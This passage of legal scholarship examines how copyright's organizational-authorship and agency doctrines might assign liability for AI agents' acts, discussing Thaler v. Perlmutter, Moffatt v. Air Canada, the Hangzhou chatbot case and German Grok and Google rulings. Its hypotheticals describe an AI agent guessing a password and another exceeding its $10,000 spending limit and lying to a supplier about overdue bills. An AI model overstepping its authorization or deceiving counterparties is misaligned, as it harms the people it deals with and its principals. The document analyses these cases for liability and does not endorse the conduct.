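For its list of factors, the Supreme Court cited section 220 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), the predecessor of the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law. Section 220 distinguishes a "servant," the old word for an employee, from an independent contractor. It is in the part on a principal's liability for torts, the wrongs for which people can sue. Section 219 makes a master liable for torts that servants commit within the scope of their employment. Section 228, which the Court cited for "scope of employment," explains which conduct that covers.

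The Court's precedents also concerned injuries. In *Kelley v. Southern Pacific Co.* (1974), for instance, a trucking company's employee fell while unloading automobiles from a train. He could sue the railroad under the federal law on railroad workers' injuries only if he was also the railroad's employee. An employer's liability for a worker's own injury differs from its liability for harm a worker does to a stranger, but the courts used the same common-law idea of employment for both.

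The test arguably works better for accidents than for copyright. A delivery driver injures people because of the manner of the work, such as driving too fast, and seldom because of its result, a delivered parcel. An employer who can control the manner can help prevent those injuries. In copyright, the parties mostly care about the product, so CCNV could lose even though it had shaped nearly everything it wanted to about the sculpture.

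AI agents resemble the driver here. A company may tell an agent to find out what a competitor charges, and the agent may get the price list by guessing a password. The company's goal was innocent, and the harm came from the means. If the company set only the goal, it could compare itself to CCNV and call the agent an independent contractor, for whose torts a client is usually not liable. But the test depends on the right to control the manner and means of the work, and a company that runs an agent can usually dictate its steps, restrict its tools and switch it off. The company's best counterargument is that no manager can follow an agent that takes thousands of steps an hour, just as Snyder could not supervise a studio in Baltimore every day. Still, the manager can decide in advance which steps the agent may take without approval, and Snyder could not set such limits on how Reid worked.

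Most of the other factors that make sense for software favor treating the agent like an employee. The company supplies the agent's accounts and much of its equipment, can give it new tasks without limit, and typically uses it for regular business. The agent has no business of its own that could absorb a loss. The factors concerning benefits and payroll taxes do not sensibly apply. The factors are less helpful when a developer controls how the model behaves and a deployer controls what it works on, because they were designed to classify a worker, not to rank two organizations that each control part of the work.

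Because of this history, copyright's success with the control test is weak evidence that the test would work for AI agents. Tort law already had the test but did not extend it to software. Copyright would have to add something tort law lacks. The obvious candidate, which Stephen Thaler tried to rely on, is the rule that treats the organization as the author of the work itself.

### A machine as the employee

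Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise." He named the machine as the only author, described the picture as created autonomously, and claimed the copyright as the machine's owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human being had created the picture. Thaler argued, among other things, that the picture was a work made for hire. He pointed out that the law already accepts companies as authors, though they are not human either. The Office's review board answered that he had no contract with the machine.

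The trial court's more basic objection was that the machine had never had a copyright that could pass to an employer. The appeals court in Washington upheld the result in March 2025. Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, wrote for the court that the Copyright Act requires a human being to author every work "in the first instance." The Act doesn't define "author," so she relied on how the rest of the statute uses the word. Authors own property from the moment they create a work, and their copyrights usually last for their lives plus 70 years. The Act also refers to authors' widows, children and nationalities, and to joint authors' intention to merge their contributions. It treats machines as tools that people own and repair.

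None of these traits is essential by itself. Nineteenth-century married women were authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights, and many authors die without children. Millett argued that the provisions as a whole make sense only for humans. She added that the Copyright Office had required a human author in its formal guidance since 1973, so Congress presumably adopted that meaning in 1976.

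Thaler's point about companies failed because the Act provides only that the employer "is considered the author," not that it is the author. Millett took "considered" to mean that a human creates the work and authorship then passes instantly to the employer by operation of law. The *Kirby* court had described the mechanism a little differently, with the hired artist never owning the copyright. On either description, a human has to create the work. Works made for hire, like any others, are protected only if they are "original works of authorship."

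Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. This might have been a better argument, but he had given it up before the Copyright Office by insisting that the machine acted alone, so the court refused to consider it. Millett noted that works made with AI can have copyright if the author is a human, the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) expects the human-authorship requirement to have little practical effect, since applicants can name such a person, but naming one does not always suffice. The Copyright Office has refused to register images from a comic book whose applicant named a human author, and in January 2025 it concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author. The Office is stricter on this than the Beijing court that accepted Li's prompts in *Li v.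 Liu*.

Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in October 2025. The government first waived its right to respond, but the Department of Justice (2025) acknowledged in a letter that the Court had requested a response anyway. In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) argued for the government that a nonhuman creator can neither enter into employment nor sign the agreement for a commissioned work. This rules out both branches of the definition. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court declined the case without comment on March 2, 2026. The denial leaves the lower court's ruling in force but does not endorse its reasoning.

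### Moving authorship and supplying an author

Work made for hire moves authorship from one person to another, so it needs a human author to begin with. Vicarious liability has the same gap, so copyright's organizational author is less of an advance on it than it first appears, at least in the United States. A court that applied the American doctrine unchanged to an AI agent's false letters would find no human who wrote them, and so could not attribute them to the organization that deployed the agent.

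A liability rule could drop the human-author requirement, though, and most of the reasons in *Thaler* would not apply to it, because they come from the wording of one property statute. An author's lifespan, for example, helps determine when a copyright expires but is irrelevant to who should compensate an investor. Millett also observed that a machine does not respond to economic incentives, so giving it authorship would not produce more art. If anything, that supports holding the organization liable, because a company does respond to the prospect of paying damages.

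Her deference to Congress is a more serious obstacle. She declined to give settled statutory words a new meaning, even for new technology, and left questions about future machines as capable as *Star Trek*'s android Data to Congress and the Copyright Office. A judge who took the same view of liability might want a statute before treating a company as the author of its agent's acts. However, American courts developed the common law of agency themselves and can extend it without waiting for Congress. Because they would be extending a rule about persons, they would have to say openly that they were applying the considerations behind the employment test to something that is not an employee.

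Treating machines as tools, as *Thaler* does and as DeMott does for agency law, might be simpler, because then no one is missing. Millett quoted a federal commission's 1978 report that compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, on the ground that a computer does only what someone directs it to do, in the way they direct. That is no longer a good description of an agent that picks its own steps. The tool view also leaves open whose tool a commercial agent is. The court did not have to decide this, because Thaler had created, operated and used his machine himself. The instance-and-expense test is more useful to a court on that question than *Thaler* is, even though Congress moved away from it.

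Dropping the requirement would also work better for some wrongs than for others. A court can treat the deletion of a customer's files as the company's act without finding a human who deleted them. But if the court called the company the author of the false letters, the investors would have the same problem proving knowledge as if it called the AI system the company's instrument.

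## Proposals to extend organizational authorship to AI conduct

Thaler lost because work made for hire needs a human author, but a legislature could remove that requirement. Several scholars have proposed similar changes, and at least one wanted the change to determine who is responsible for harm as well as who owns the copyright. Others would use agency or accident law, rather than copyright, to hold the organization behind an AI system responsible.

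### From owning a machine's work to answering for it

In *Coding Creativity* (2012), the law professor Annemarie Bridy argues that all creativity is algorithmic, so works that computers produce autonomously fit existing copyright law better than they seem to. In *The Evolution of Authorship* (2016), she discusses AARON, a painting program that the art professor Harold Cohen spent decades refining. Cohen wrote the code, but he didn't paint the pictures and couldn't predict exactly how they would look, so she thinks it would be a mistake to call him their author. She also considers it impracticable to give the copyright to the program. She proposes instead that Congress extend the definition of work made for hire to works that computers prepare autonomously, and points out that the law already accepts companies as authors. Thaler later made the same point in court, asking judges for a change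 that Bridy had left to Congress.

Such an amendment would have to say who the employer is. Bridy mentions New Zealand and the United Kingdom, where copyright in a computer-generated work belongs to whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary" to create it. That rule works well enough for Dreamwriter, which Tencent ran from start to finish. With a typical AI agent, the developer, the deployer and the user have all made necessary arrangements, so the rule doesn't identify a single employer.

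In *Generating Rembrandt*, first published in 2017, the law professor Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid (2024) assigns both ownership of an AI system's work and responsibility for it to the user, which can be a company or a government as well as a person. Her main example is The Next Rembrandt, a 2016 project whose software learned Rembrandt's style and produced a new painting. So many people worked on it that dividing the copyright among them would be extremely difficult. She would treat the AI system as a creative employee or contractor of ING, which operated the project. ING would own the painting and would also answer for any harm or infringement. She suggests that the user may be whoever tells the machine what to make, or whoever takes the financial risk of buying or hiring it. This is close to the old American test of "instance and expense."

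*Do Androids Dream of Copyright?* (Jung 2020) also starts from work made for hire, adds the British rule, and makes the programmer the "author-in-law." Two scholars have thus started from the same doctrine and chosen parties at opposite ends of the supply chain, which is a problem for using the doctrine to identify the right defendant.

Yanisky-Ravid wants her model to help with tort and criminal law too, including accidents caused by self-driving cars, but her arguments for this are weak. She says the work-made-for-hire doctrine already makes the employer accountable for harm the work causes. But the statute treats the employer as the author only "for purposes of this title," meaning copyright law. If an employee injures someone, the employer pays because of vicarious liability, which would apply even if copyright did not exist. She also argues that copyright is a suitable starting point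 because AI systems are copyrightable software. But the developer usually owns that copyright, so this is a better argument for suing the developer than the user.

Her practical argument is more convincing. A user who owns what the system makes, and pays for the damage it does, has a reason to run it carefully. She also acknowledges problems with the model, asking what happens when a system works outside the scope of its "employment" or produces actions that copyright does not cover, and she expects the model to need new legislation. Both questions are minor for a painting machine but central for AI agents, because most of what an agent does is not a work in the copyright sense.

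### Giving up on tracing who did what

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, begin with a practical difficulty. Someone who writes a report with an AI agent reacts to its drafts while it adapts to their comments, and after enough rounds nobody can say which ideas came from which of them. Work made for hire is no help, since a court would first have to find an employee who had directed the AI closely enough to be the author. Mukherjee and Chang therefore propose a default they call "functional equivalence." If the parties kept reasonable records and the contributions still can't be separated, the law should treat human and AI contributions as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibility. The default works differently in each field:

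- In copyright, the law would presume that the author is the human who orchestrated the work or the entity that commissioned it. To benefit, the applicant must name the person who initiated and orchestrated the work, keep logs, and certify that a human reviewed and approved the final version. Clear evidence that the AI worked purely autonomously would defeat the presumption.
- In patent law, the inventor would be whoever orchestrated the discovery, checked the result and put it into practice, even if the AI had the crucial idea.
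- In tort, developers of high-risk systems might face strict liability, which does not depend on fault, and the organizations that deploy them would face broader liability than now. Either could reduce what it owes by proving that it had tested and monitored the system properly. For common, smaller harms, a no-fault fund like the American one for vaccine injuries could pay the victims.

The copyright presumption fails if the AI acted alone. A liability rule with the same exception would release the company in exactly the cases where the victim has nobody else to sue. Mukherjee and Chang avoid this by basing tort liability on control over design and deployment. They support the template's premise that courts should stop trying to trace each contribution, but they don't recommend copying its rule.

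Mukherjee and Chang's second paper, *Operational Agency* (2026), takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes that courts use evidence of how the AI system operated in place of evidence about a human mind. The system's goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care someone took. A court would then graph how the developer, the deployer, the user and anyone who customized the model influenced the result, and divide the blame accordingly.

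This method could help prove knowledge in the case of the false letters to investors. If the system's records showed that it had rated a claim as probably untrue and sent it anyway because the claim won signatures, a court would have evidence of something resembling knowledge. The court would still need a reason to count that as the company's knowledge. The method also depends on records that the company holds.

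### Reaching the organization without copyright

The most direct alternative is in *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022), which proposes that a corporation "employs" an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for the algorithm's civil and criminal harms as if a human employee had caused them.

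Requiring both control and benefit, as Diamantis does, rules out some poor candidates. The sponsor of the website in *Batzel v. Smith* may have hoped to benefit from the site but had no control over its posts. A university that can disconnect a student's bot from its network has some control but doesn't benefit from the bot. Diamantis's conditions lack a sponsorship test, though, which would be useful when a developer collects a monthly fee for an agent and can update it at will. That developer might satisfy both conditions alongside the deployer, but only the deployer set the agent to work on the task that went wrong.

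Treating the algorithm as an employee leaves open how software can be negligent. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis proposes that an algorithm would be negligent if it caused injuries at a higher rate than all participants in the same activity, human and AI, combined. If delivery vehicles of all kinds injured two people per million miles, a self-driving van that injured three over that distance would be negligent, but a van that injured only one would not. The standard would become stricter as AI systems improved.

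*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, published in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, proposes treating autonomous machines as legal agents that are not legal persons. This avoids the American Law Institute's requirement that an agency relationship be between two persons. Whoever deploys a machine would be liable for the torts it causes "in the course of deployment." Courts have decades of cases on what the course of employment includes, but not on the course of deployment.

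Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that the law doesn't need a new device because traditional tort doctrines are flexible enough to deal with AI, as they were with earlier inventions. Lior acknowledges that the opacity of AI systems makes it harder to connect a harm to a human. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, sets out criteria for models of vicarious liability for algorithms, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most existing models fail them.

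### What the template has going for it

A company that replaces its purchasing staff with software saves their salaries and escapes vicarious liability for any of them who cheats a supplier. Diamantis reports that some corporations are already automating quickly to limit their legal risk. An organizational author gets the revenue from a work and cannot say that the work belongs to its staff when that is more convenient. A similar liability rule would make a company that gains from an AI agent's conduct also bear the losses from that conduct.

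The template would also spare victims an investigation they can't carry out. A supplier cannot tell whether a false statement came from the model's training, the buyer's instructions or an employee's careless prompt. Even investigators with full access may end up blaming whoever is nearest. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators criticized both the safety driver's inattention and the company's risk assessment. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and legal responsibility fell on the driver. Mukherjee and Chang cite this as an example of a "moral crumple zone," a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. If the AI's act counts as the organization's from the start, no one has to trace its cause until the organization asks its AI vendor or developer to share the cost. Those parties have contracts,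 logs and the money to pursue the dispute.

Sponsorship, control and benefit are familiar tests, which helps companies and insurers predict results. Supporters can also point to this, but it is a weak argument for copyright in particular, since agency law already has the control test. The copyright rule worth borrowing is the one that makes the organization the author from the outset.

### Where authorship and liability differ

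Organizations want to be authors but not defendants, so they will offer different evidence when the question is liability. Tencent readily explained how its team had set up Dreamwriter when it claimed copyright. If the software had libeled someone, Tencent would have had reason to say that it wrote by itself, and perhaps to keep fewer records in the future. Mukherjee and Chang's copyright presumption relies on the applicant to supply the logs, which makes sense only because the applicant wants the copyright.

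A court can reduce this problem by starting from facts that outsiders can see, such as whose name appears on the messages, whose account pays, and who announced the service. It could presume from these facts that the act is the company's and leave the company to prove otherwise. Mukherjee and Chang's discount for testing and monitoring would then give the company a reason to keep records. The discount should reduce what the company owes without affecting attribution, since otherwise a well-documented agent's acts would be attributed to no one. Courts could also hold companies to what they say elsewhere. If a company tells its shareholders that its agents negotiated millions in savings, it will have trouble denying its involvement in those negotiations to a supplier.

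A more basic difference is that somebody usually decides to publish a work. Marvel could reject Jack Kirby's pages, and CCNV could have refused Reid's statue. An agent may have transferred the money or deleted the files before anyone at the company knows, without the organization ever adopting the act as its own.

The Dreamwriter case partly answers this objection, because the court treated an automatically published article as Tencent's. Tencent had made its decision earlier, when it connected the software to its website. A company makes a similar decision when it gives an agent a payment account and chooses which actions need approval. Still, Tencent could guess fairly well what it was approving, while someone who gives a modern agent broad access has much less idea what it will do. That is a reason to give agents less access, but hardly a reason to shift the risk to the people who deal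 with them.

Copyright's authorship rules also mostly divide rights among people who chose to deal with each other. An employer and an employee who dislike the default can agree in writing, before work begins, that the employee will own the copyright. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot has no such chance to negotiate with its owner. An error about authorship may send royalties to the wrong party, while an error in attributing an AI agent's conduct can leave an injured person without compensation or make a blameless firm pay.

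The contrast isn't complete, because copyright binds everyone. Yingxun had no contract with Tencent and had to pay it anyway. But Yingxun chose to copy the article, so a narrower form of the objection still holds. The best response is to leave out the part of the template that lets the parties agree otherwise. A developer and a deployer could still decide by contract which of them ultimately bears a loss, but their contract would not affect the victim's claim. With that change, the rule looks less like copyright and more like an employer's liability for accidents, which courts developed to cover harm to strangers.

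### A purchasing agent that overspends and lies

Suppose a chain of garden stores uses an AI agent to restock its shelves and authorizes it to spend up to $10,000 per order. A supplier of patio heaters offers a bulk discount, and the agent orders $45,000 worth. To get 60 days to pay, it tells the supplier that the company has no overdue bills, when the company has several. The supplier doesn't know about the limit and ships the heaters. An order form and a one-line assurance are hardly works of authorship, so copyright's rules can apply here only by analogy.

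The company set up the agent to buy stock and let it order in the company's name, so the sponsorship test is met if the activity was buying stock. If the activity was placing a $45,000 order, the company did not initiate it and had in effect forbidden it. Dreamwriter never broke an instruction from Tencent, so the Shenzhen court did not face this problem. The broader description seems right here because the supplier could see the company's name but not its limit. The record company in *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* was in much the same position when its agent ignored a private restriction on singers' pay. The case would be closer if the supplier had known about the limit, or if the company had never before ordered more than $2,000 of anything.

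Control is easier to establish. Only someone with the right to direct the agent could have set a limit for it, so the limit is evidence of the company's control. The company had that right whether it made its payment system reject larger orders or merely wrote the limit into the agent's instructions, though the second choice looks careless. The company also wanted stock to sell, which satisfies the benefit requirement if intended benefit counts. If the benefit must be actual, the company has received one only if it keeps the heaters. If it sells them knowing how the agent bought them, it has probably ratified the order anyway.

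The order therefore passes all three tests, though sponsorship depends on the broad description. The remaining question is whether the company should owe the whole $45,000. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang note that Roman law made a master fully liable for a transaction he had ordered an enslaved person to make. If he had only given that person a fund to manage, he was liable up to the fund's value. If the agent's $10,000 limit worked like the fund, the company would owe $10,000 and the supplier would bear the risk of the other $35,000. That would be reasonable if the supplier could look up the limit before shipping. Since it couldn't, the supplier would have to pay for a restriction that only the company knew about.

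Suppliers routinely ask about credit, so an agent that negotiates with them will probably have to discuss it. The company sponsored those negotiations and therefore, on the broad description, the agent's false statement about credit. This would be less clear if the agent's only job had been to place orders at list prices.

The company had the right to forbid statements about its finances or to require approval for them, but it had less practical power over them than over the order. Software can instantly compare a price with a limit, but checking a statement requires a person or system with access to the facts. The developer trained the model and may have had more influence over its tendency to invent reassuring answers. The control test still counts against the company, but it gives the supplier a reason to look at the developer as well. The company presumably wanted good terms and not a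 lie, but it benefited from the lie by getting 60 days of credit at the supplier's risk.

So the statement is also the company's, though the case is closer than it was for the order. Attributing the order to the company gives the supplier a contract and the right to demand the price. Once the statement is attributed, the supplier must still show that making it was wrongful, and fraud generally requires knowledge or recklessness. If the agent had read the unpaid invoices in the company's own files that morning, a court following *Operational Agency* could treat this as a substitute for knowledge. If the agent had never seen the accounts, the supplier would do better to argue that the company was careless to let the agent discuss credit.

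Diamantis's negligence standard would compare the agent with other buyers. If human and AI buyers together made three false statements per thousand orders, an agent that made five would be negligent, but an agent that made one would not, even though this supplier received it. If the supplier also could not prove fraud or carelessness by the company, it could collect the price of the heaters but no damages for the false statement.

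## Chatbots that speak for a company: Air Canada, Hangzhou and Grok

The supplier of the patio heaters had to show that the false assurance about credit was the garden company's statement, and then that making it was wrongful. Judges in Canada, China and Germany have faced the same two issues with real chatbots. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's bad advice. A Chinese developer did not have to honor its chatbot's promise of compensation. A German court treated a false post by the chatbot Grok as the statement of xAI, the company that runs it.

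### Bad advice about a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the site replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page whose rule excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

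Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called this "a remarkable submission." The airline's argument was broader than that, since it would also have excused Air Canada from liability for what its human staff told customers. Vicarious liability would have defeated the argument even if the chatbot had been an employee.

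Rivers rejected this argument in a few sentences. The chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website," and the airline was responsible for all the information on that site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers did not ask who had built the chatbot or how it worked. His reasoning is close to DeMott's view of software as an instrument.

Attribution alone did not win the case. Moffatt had not named a legal basis for the claim, so Rivers treated it as one for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone relies on. Moffatt had to prove that:

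- Air Canada owed a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. It disputed Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot by arguing that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another, or trust the linked page more than the chatbot. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

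The finding of negligence is the least supported part of the decision. Air Canada gave Rivers no evidence of how it had tested the chatbot, and he seems to have inferred carelessness from the error itself and the airline's failure to explain it. Records of sensible testing might have helped the airline on negligence. Its defense based on contract terms in its tariff also failed, because it did not produce those terms.

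Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put customers where they would have been without the false statement, not to enforce the statement as a promise. The award still gave Moffatt, in effect, the discount that the chatbot had described.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the campuses. He corrected it, but the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report for the *People's Court Daily* (宋 and 吴, 2026). When he then gave it the university's own admissions information, the chatbot conceded the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there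 for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed. Song and Wang (2026) note in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* that the court announced on December 29, 2025 that the judgment was already in effect. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, instead dates the dismissal to January 2026, when the case attracted wide press coverage. The court had not published the full judgment when Song and Wang wrote in February, so they and other commentators relied on summaries.

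The user argued first that the provider was bound by the promise. Under Chinese civil law, this required a "declaration of will," an outward expression of someone's intention to create a legal obligation. The court gave four reasons why the provider had made no such declaration:

- The chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the provider's agent, representative or messenger.
- The provider had not used the chatbot as a tool to set or convey a promise of compensation.
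- Social expectations and trade customs did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the provider had agreed to be bound by what the chatbot generated.

The first reason is too broad by itself, because customers can make contracts through an online shop's ordering system, which is not a legal person either. The second reason narrows it by implying that a company can express its will through software if it uses the software for that purpose. In the Dreamwriter case, Tencent's general wish to publish market reports was enough to make it the author of one, but the Hangzhou court required more to bind a company to a machine's text.

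The user also argued that the false information had harmed him because he missed a chance to apply and spent time checking facts. The court held that he had to prove fault, applying the general fault rule in Article 1165 of China's Civil Code instead of product liability, which does not require fault. It classified the chatbot as a service, partly because the chatbot has no specific use and there is no practical standard for inspecting its quality. The judges added that false information is not usually highly dangerous, that providers cannot adequately foresee or control what their chatbots generate, and that stricter liability could hold back the industry. The argument about control has the drawback of favoring providers that control their systems less.

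The court said reasonable care requires providers to strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers can be wrong, and take the industry's usual technical measures to improve accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the ruling for the newspaper, explains that a provider is at fault whenever its system generates illegal content, but only has to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. Song and Wang add that the court expects more of services in sensitive fields such as health care and psychological counseling.

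This provider had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. The court found no fault, no proof of loss and no sign that the error had materially affected the user's decision about applying. Any one of these findings would have defeated the claim. The last is unsurprising, because the user had corrected the chatbot during the same conversation.

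### Grok's post about Campact

On August 6, 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a German user with a list of organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The post said that one of them, the campaign group Campact, got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact obtained a temporary injunction against xAI.

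The Hamburg Regional Court issued the injunction on September 23 without a hearing because the post was still online. In LG Hamburg (2025), the judges treated the statement as false because xAI had to show that such a damaging claim was true and submitted nothing on the point. They held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, because users would not discount it for that reason, especially since Grok described its statements as based on facts. The court held xAI responsible for what the AI wrote there because xAI operated the account, and found that xAI had in any case made the statement its own by presenting it on its account.

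Under the order, xAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but Campact receives no damages. German law does not require fault for an injunction of this kind, so the judges did not have to consider whether xAI had been careless. According to the published text, it is unknown whether the order is final.

The Hamburg judges explained in only two sentences why the statement was xAI's own. A Munich court gave a much fuller explanation when it ruled against Google in May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a publisher's name. When someone ran that search, an AI-written summary said the publisher was known for dubious practices and connected it to companies with which it had no relationship.

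Under German case law, website operators adopt other people's content as their own if a reasonable user would conclude that they have taken responsibility for it, though courts are supposed to be cautious about finding this. The Munich judges thought the summary was Google's own statement because it organized the material in new words and drew a connection that appeared on none of the linked pages. They attributed it to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. In *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual, because German courts have long treated conventional search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they display.

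The judges also worried that a narrower rule would leave victims without an adequate remedy. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the false connection. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a false statement that took some work to disprove. The law firm SKW Schwarz summarizes the resulting principle as holding the provider liable "as if it had authored the content itself." This is very close to copyright's rule that an organization can be an author, though the judges did not rely on copyright to reach it.

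However, the judges held Google responsible as an author without giving it an author's full freedom of expression. Some of the summary counted as opinion, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. The judges gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion and it did not reflect any person's conviction. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the Munich ruling and a Berlin ruling from a few days later as part of an emerging debate, so other courts may not follow Munich.

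The closest German counterpart to Moffatt's case concerns Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine business. Its website's chatbot falsely described its two doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so the answers were not the company's conduct. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed in May 2026. The judges inferred that Aesthetify had controlled the chatbot because, after a consumer association complained, it easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. They accepted that no human had decided on the individual answers, but the company had decided to use the chatbot and how to set it up. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) adds that Aesthetify would have been responsible even if the chatbot had been programmed with only correct data. The court allowed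 an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final as of June 2026.

### Why the Hangzhou provider won

The Hangzhou provider ran the app where its chatbot made the promise, just as Air Canada ran its website and xAI ran Grok's account. Ownership of the app, website or account therefore cannot explain why only the Hangzhou provider won.

The chatbot's task explains more of the difference between the Air Canada and Hangzhou cases. Air Canada used its chatbot to answer customers' questions, and Moffatt asked about the airline's own fares. The Hangzhou provider offered a tool for questions about almost anything and had no special connection to the university. Nothing suggests that the provider had assigned the chatbot to settle complaints.

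The China Consumers Association, a government-backed body, makes a similar distinction. According to 齐 (2026), *AI客服承诺不实怎么办*, the Association considers the output of a business's own AI customer service part of the service the business provides, whereas a third party's general chatbot usually cannot speak for a merchant. In one complaint, a used-car app's official chatbot told a buyer that the 28,700 yuan price included the transfer fee. After he paid a 2,000 yuan deposit, a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. The Association's view does not bind courts, but it suggests that the Hangzhou ruling would not help the car dealer much.

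The chatbot's task does not explain the Grok order, though, because Grok is also a general chatbot and xAI has no special connection to Campact. The important difference is who complained. The Hangzhou user had accepted the provider's terms and could see its warnings in the interface, while Campact took no part in the conversation. A warning may give a user reason to doubt an answer, but it does much less to protect someone whose reputation suffers when other people believe the answer.

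Disclaimers played a different role in each case. In Hangzhou, they helped show that the provider had taken reasonable care and that the user had no good reason to rely on the promise. Rivers mentioned no warning about the chatbot's accuracy, and the correct policy on another page did not serve as one. Grok described its own statements as factual, which had nearly the opposite effect. Google argued in Munich that users know they should check AI summaries, but the judges replied that being able to check a false statement does not excuse the person who makes it. They added that the summaries would lose much of their value if everyone had to check all the links.

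These rulings partly address the earlier worry that organizations could escape responsibility by attaching a notice to every message. A notice can reasonably affect whether a user was entitled to rely on a message, but it should not change whose message it was, since a company could then disown its entire customer service with one sentence. The Consumers Association has received complaints about businesses that try this by telling customers that AI answers do not represent the company's position.

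The legal basis of the claim also matters. Moffatt had to prove only that Air Canada had carelessly given false information, not that it had agreed to anything. The Hangzhou user relied partly on a promise, so he had to show that the provider intended to make it. His separate claim about careless information failed for lack of fault, loss and causation. If he had missed an application deadline because of the chatbot, he might have proved loss and causation, but the provider's warnings and technical measures would still have been a defense.

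None of these rulings decides whether a clear promise from a company's own customer-service chatbot is binding. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post from a Syracuse University law journal, cites an anonymous account from February 2026 of a British business whose chatbot offered a customer 80% off. The customer then placed an order for more than £8,000. The post recommends applying established agency principles to such cases. Under apparent authority, a 10% discount would probably bind the business, but 80% off might look like a mistake even from a human salesperson.

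### How the three tests come out

The best evidence of sponsorship in these cases is that the organizations published the chatbots' statements under their own names. A company can hardly claim not to know what is running on its own website. The companies also ran these channels themselves, whereas Recovery Express only let Arillotta use its name in his e-mail address.

The strength of this evidence depends on what people expect from the channel. A word processor displays its maker's name, but nobody thinks the maker wrote the letters typed in it. Customers visit an airline's website to find out what the airline offers, so they reasonably take its chatbot's answers as the airline's. A general chatbot in a private conversation falls between these two. The case for sponsorship is stronger when the operator also lets the chatbot post publicly from a company account, as xAI did.

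Air Canada and xAI therefore pass the sponsorship test. The Hangzhou provider passes only if the activity is described broadly, as answering users' questions, rather than as promising compensation. The broader description seemed right for the purchasing agent because the supplier could not see the agent's spending limit. It is less convincing in Hangzhou, where the user could see warnings about the chatbot's limitations.

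All three companies also pass the control test, since each could change its system or switch it off. They differed in how easily they could have prevented the error. Air Canada had one bereavement policy and could have tested its chatbot with a few dozen questions about it. The Hangzhou provider could not realistically have checked every possible statement about every university, but it could probably have blocked most promises of money with a filter like the one Aesthetify added. The court's concern about limited control therefore applies better to the false information about the campus than to the promise.

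Air Canada passes the benefit test most easily, because it wanted to sell tickets and sold Moffatt two at full price. xAI and the Hangzhou provider presumably benefit when people use their chatbots, but xAI gained nothing obvious from the falsehood about Campact, and a promise to pay 100,000 yuan could only cost the Hangzhou provider money. These two companies pass only if the test considers the benefit from the service as a whole, not from the particular statement. That version seems better, since hardly any company benefits from a chatbot's mistakes.

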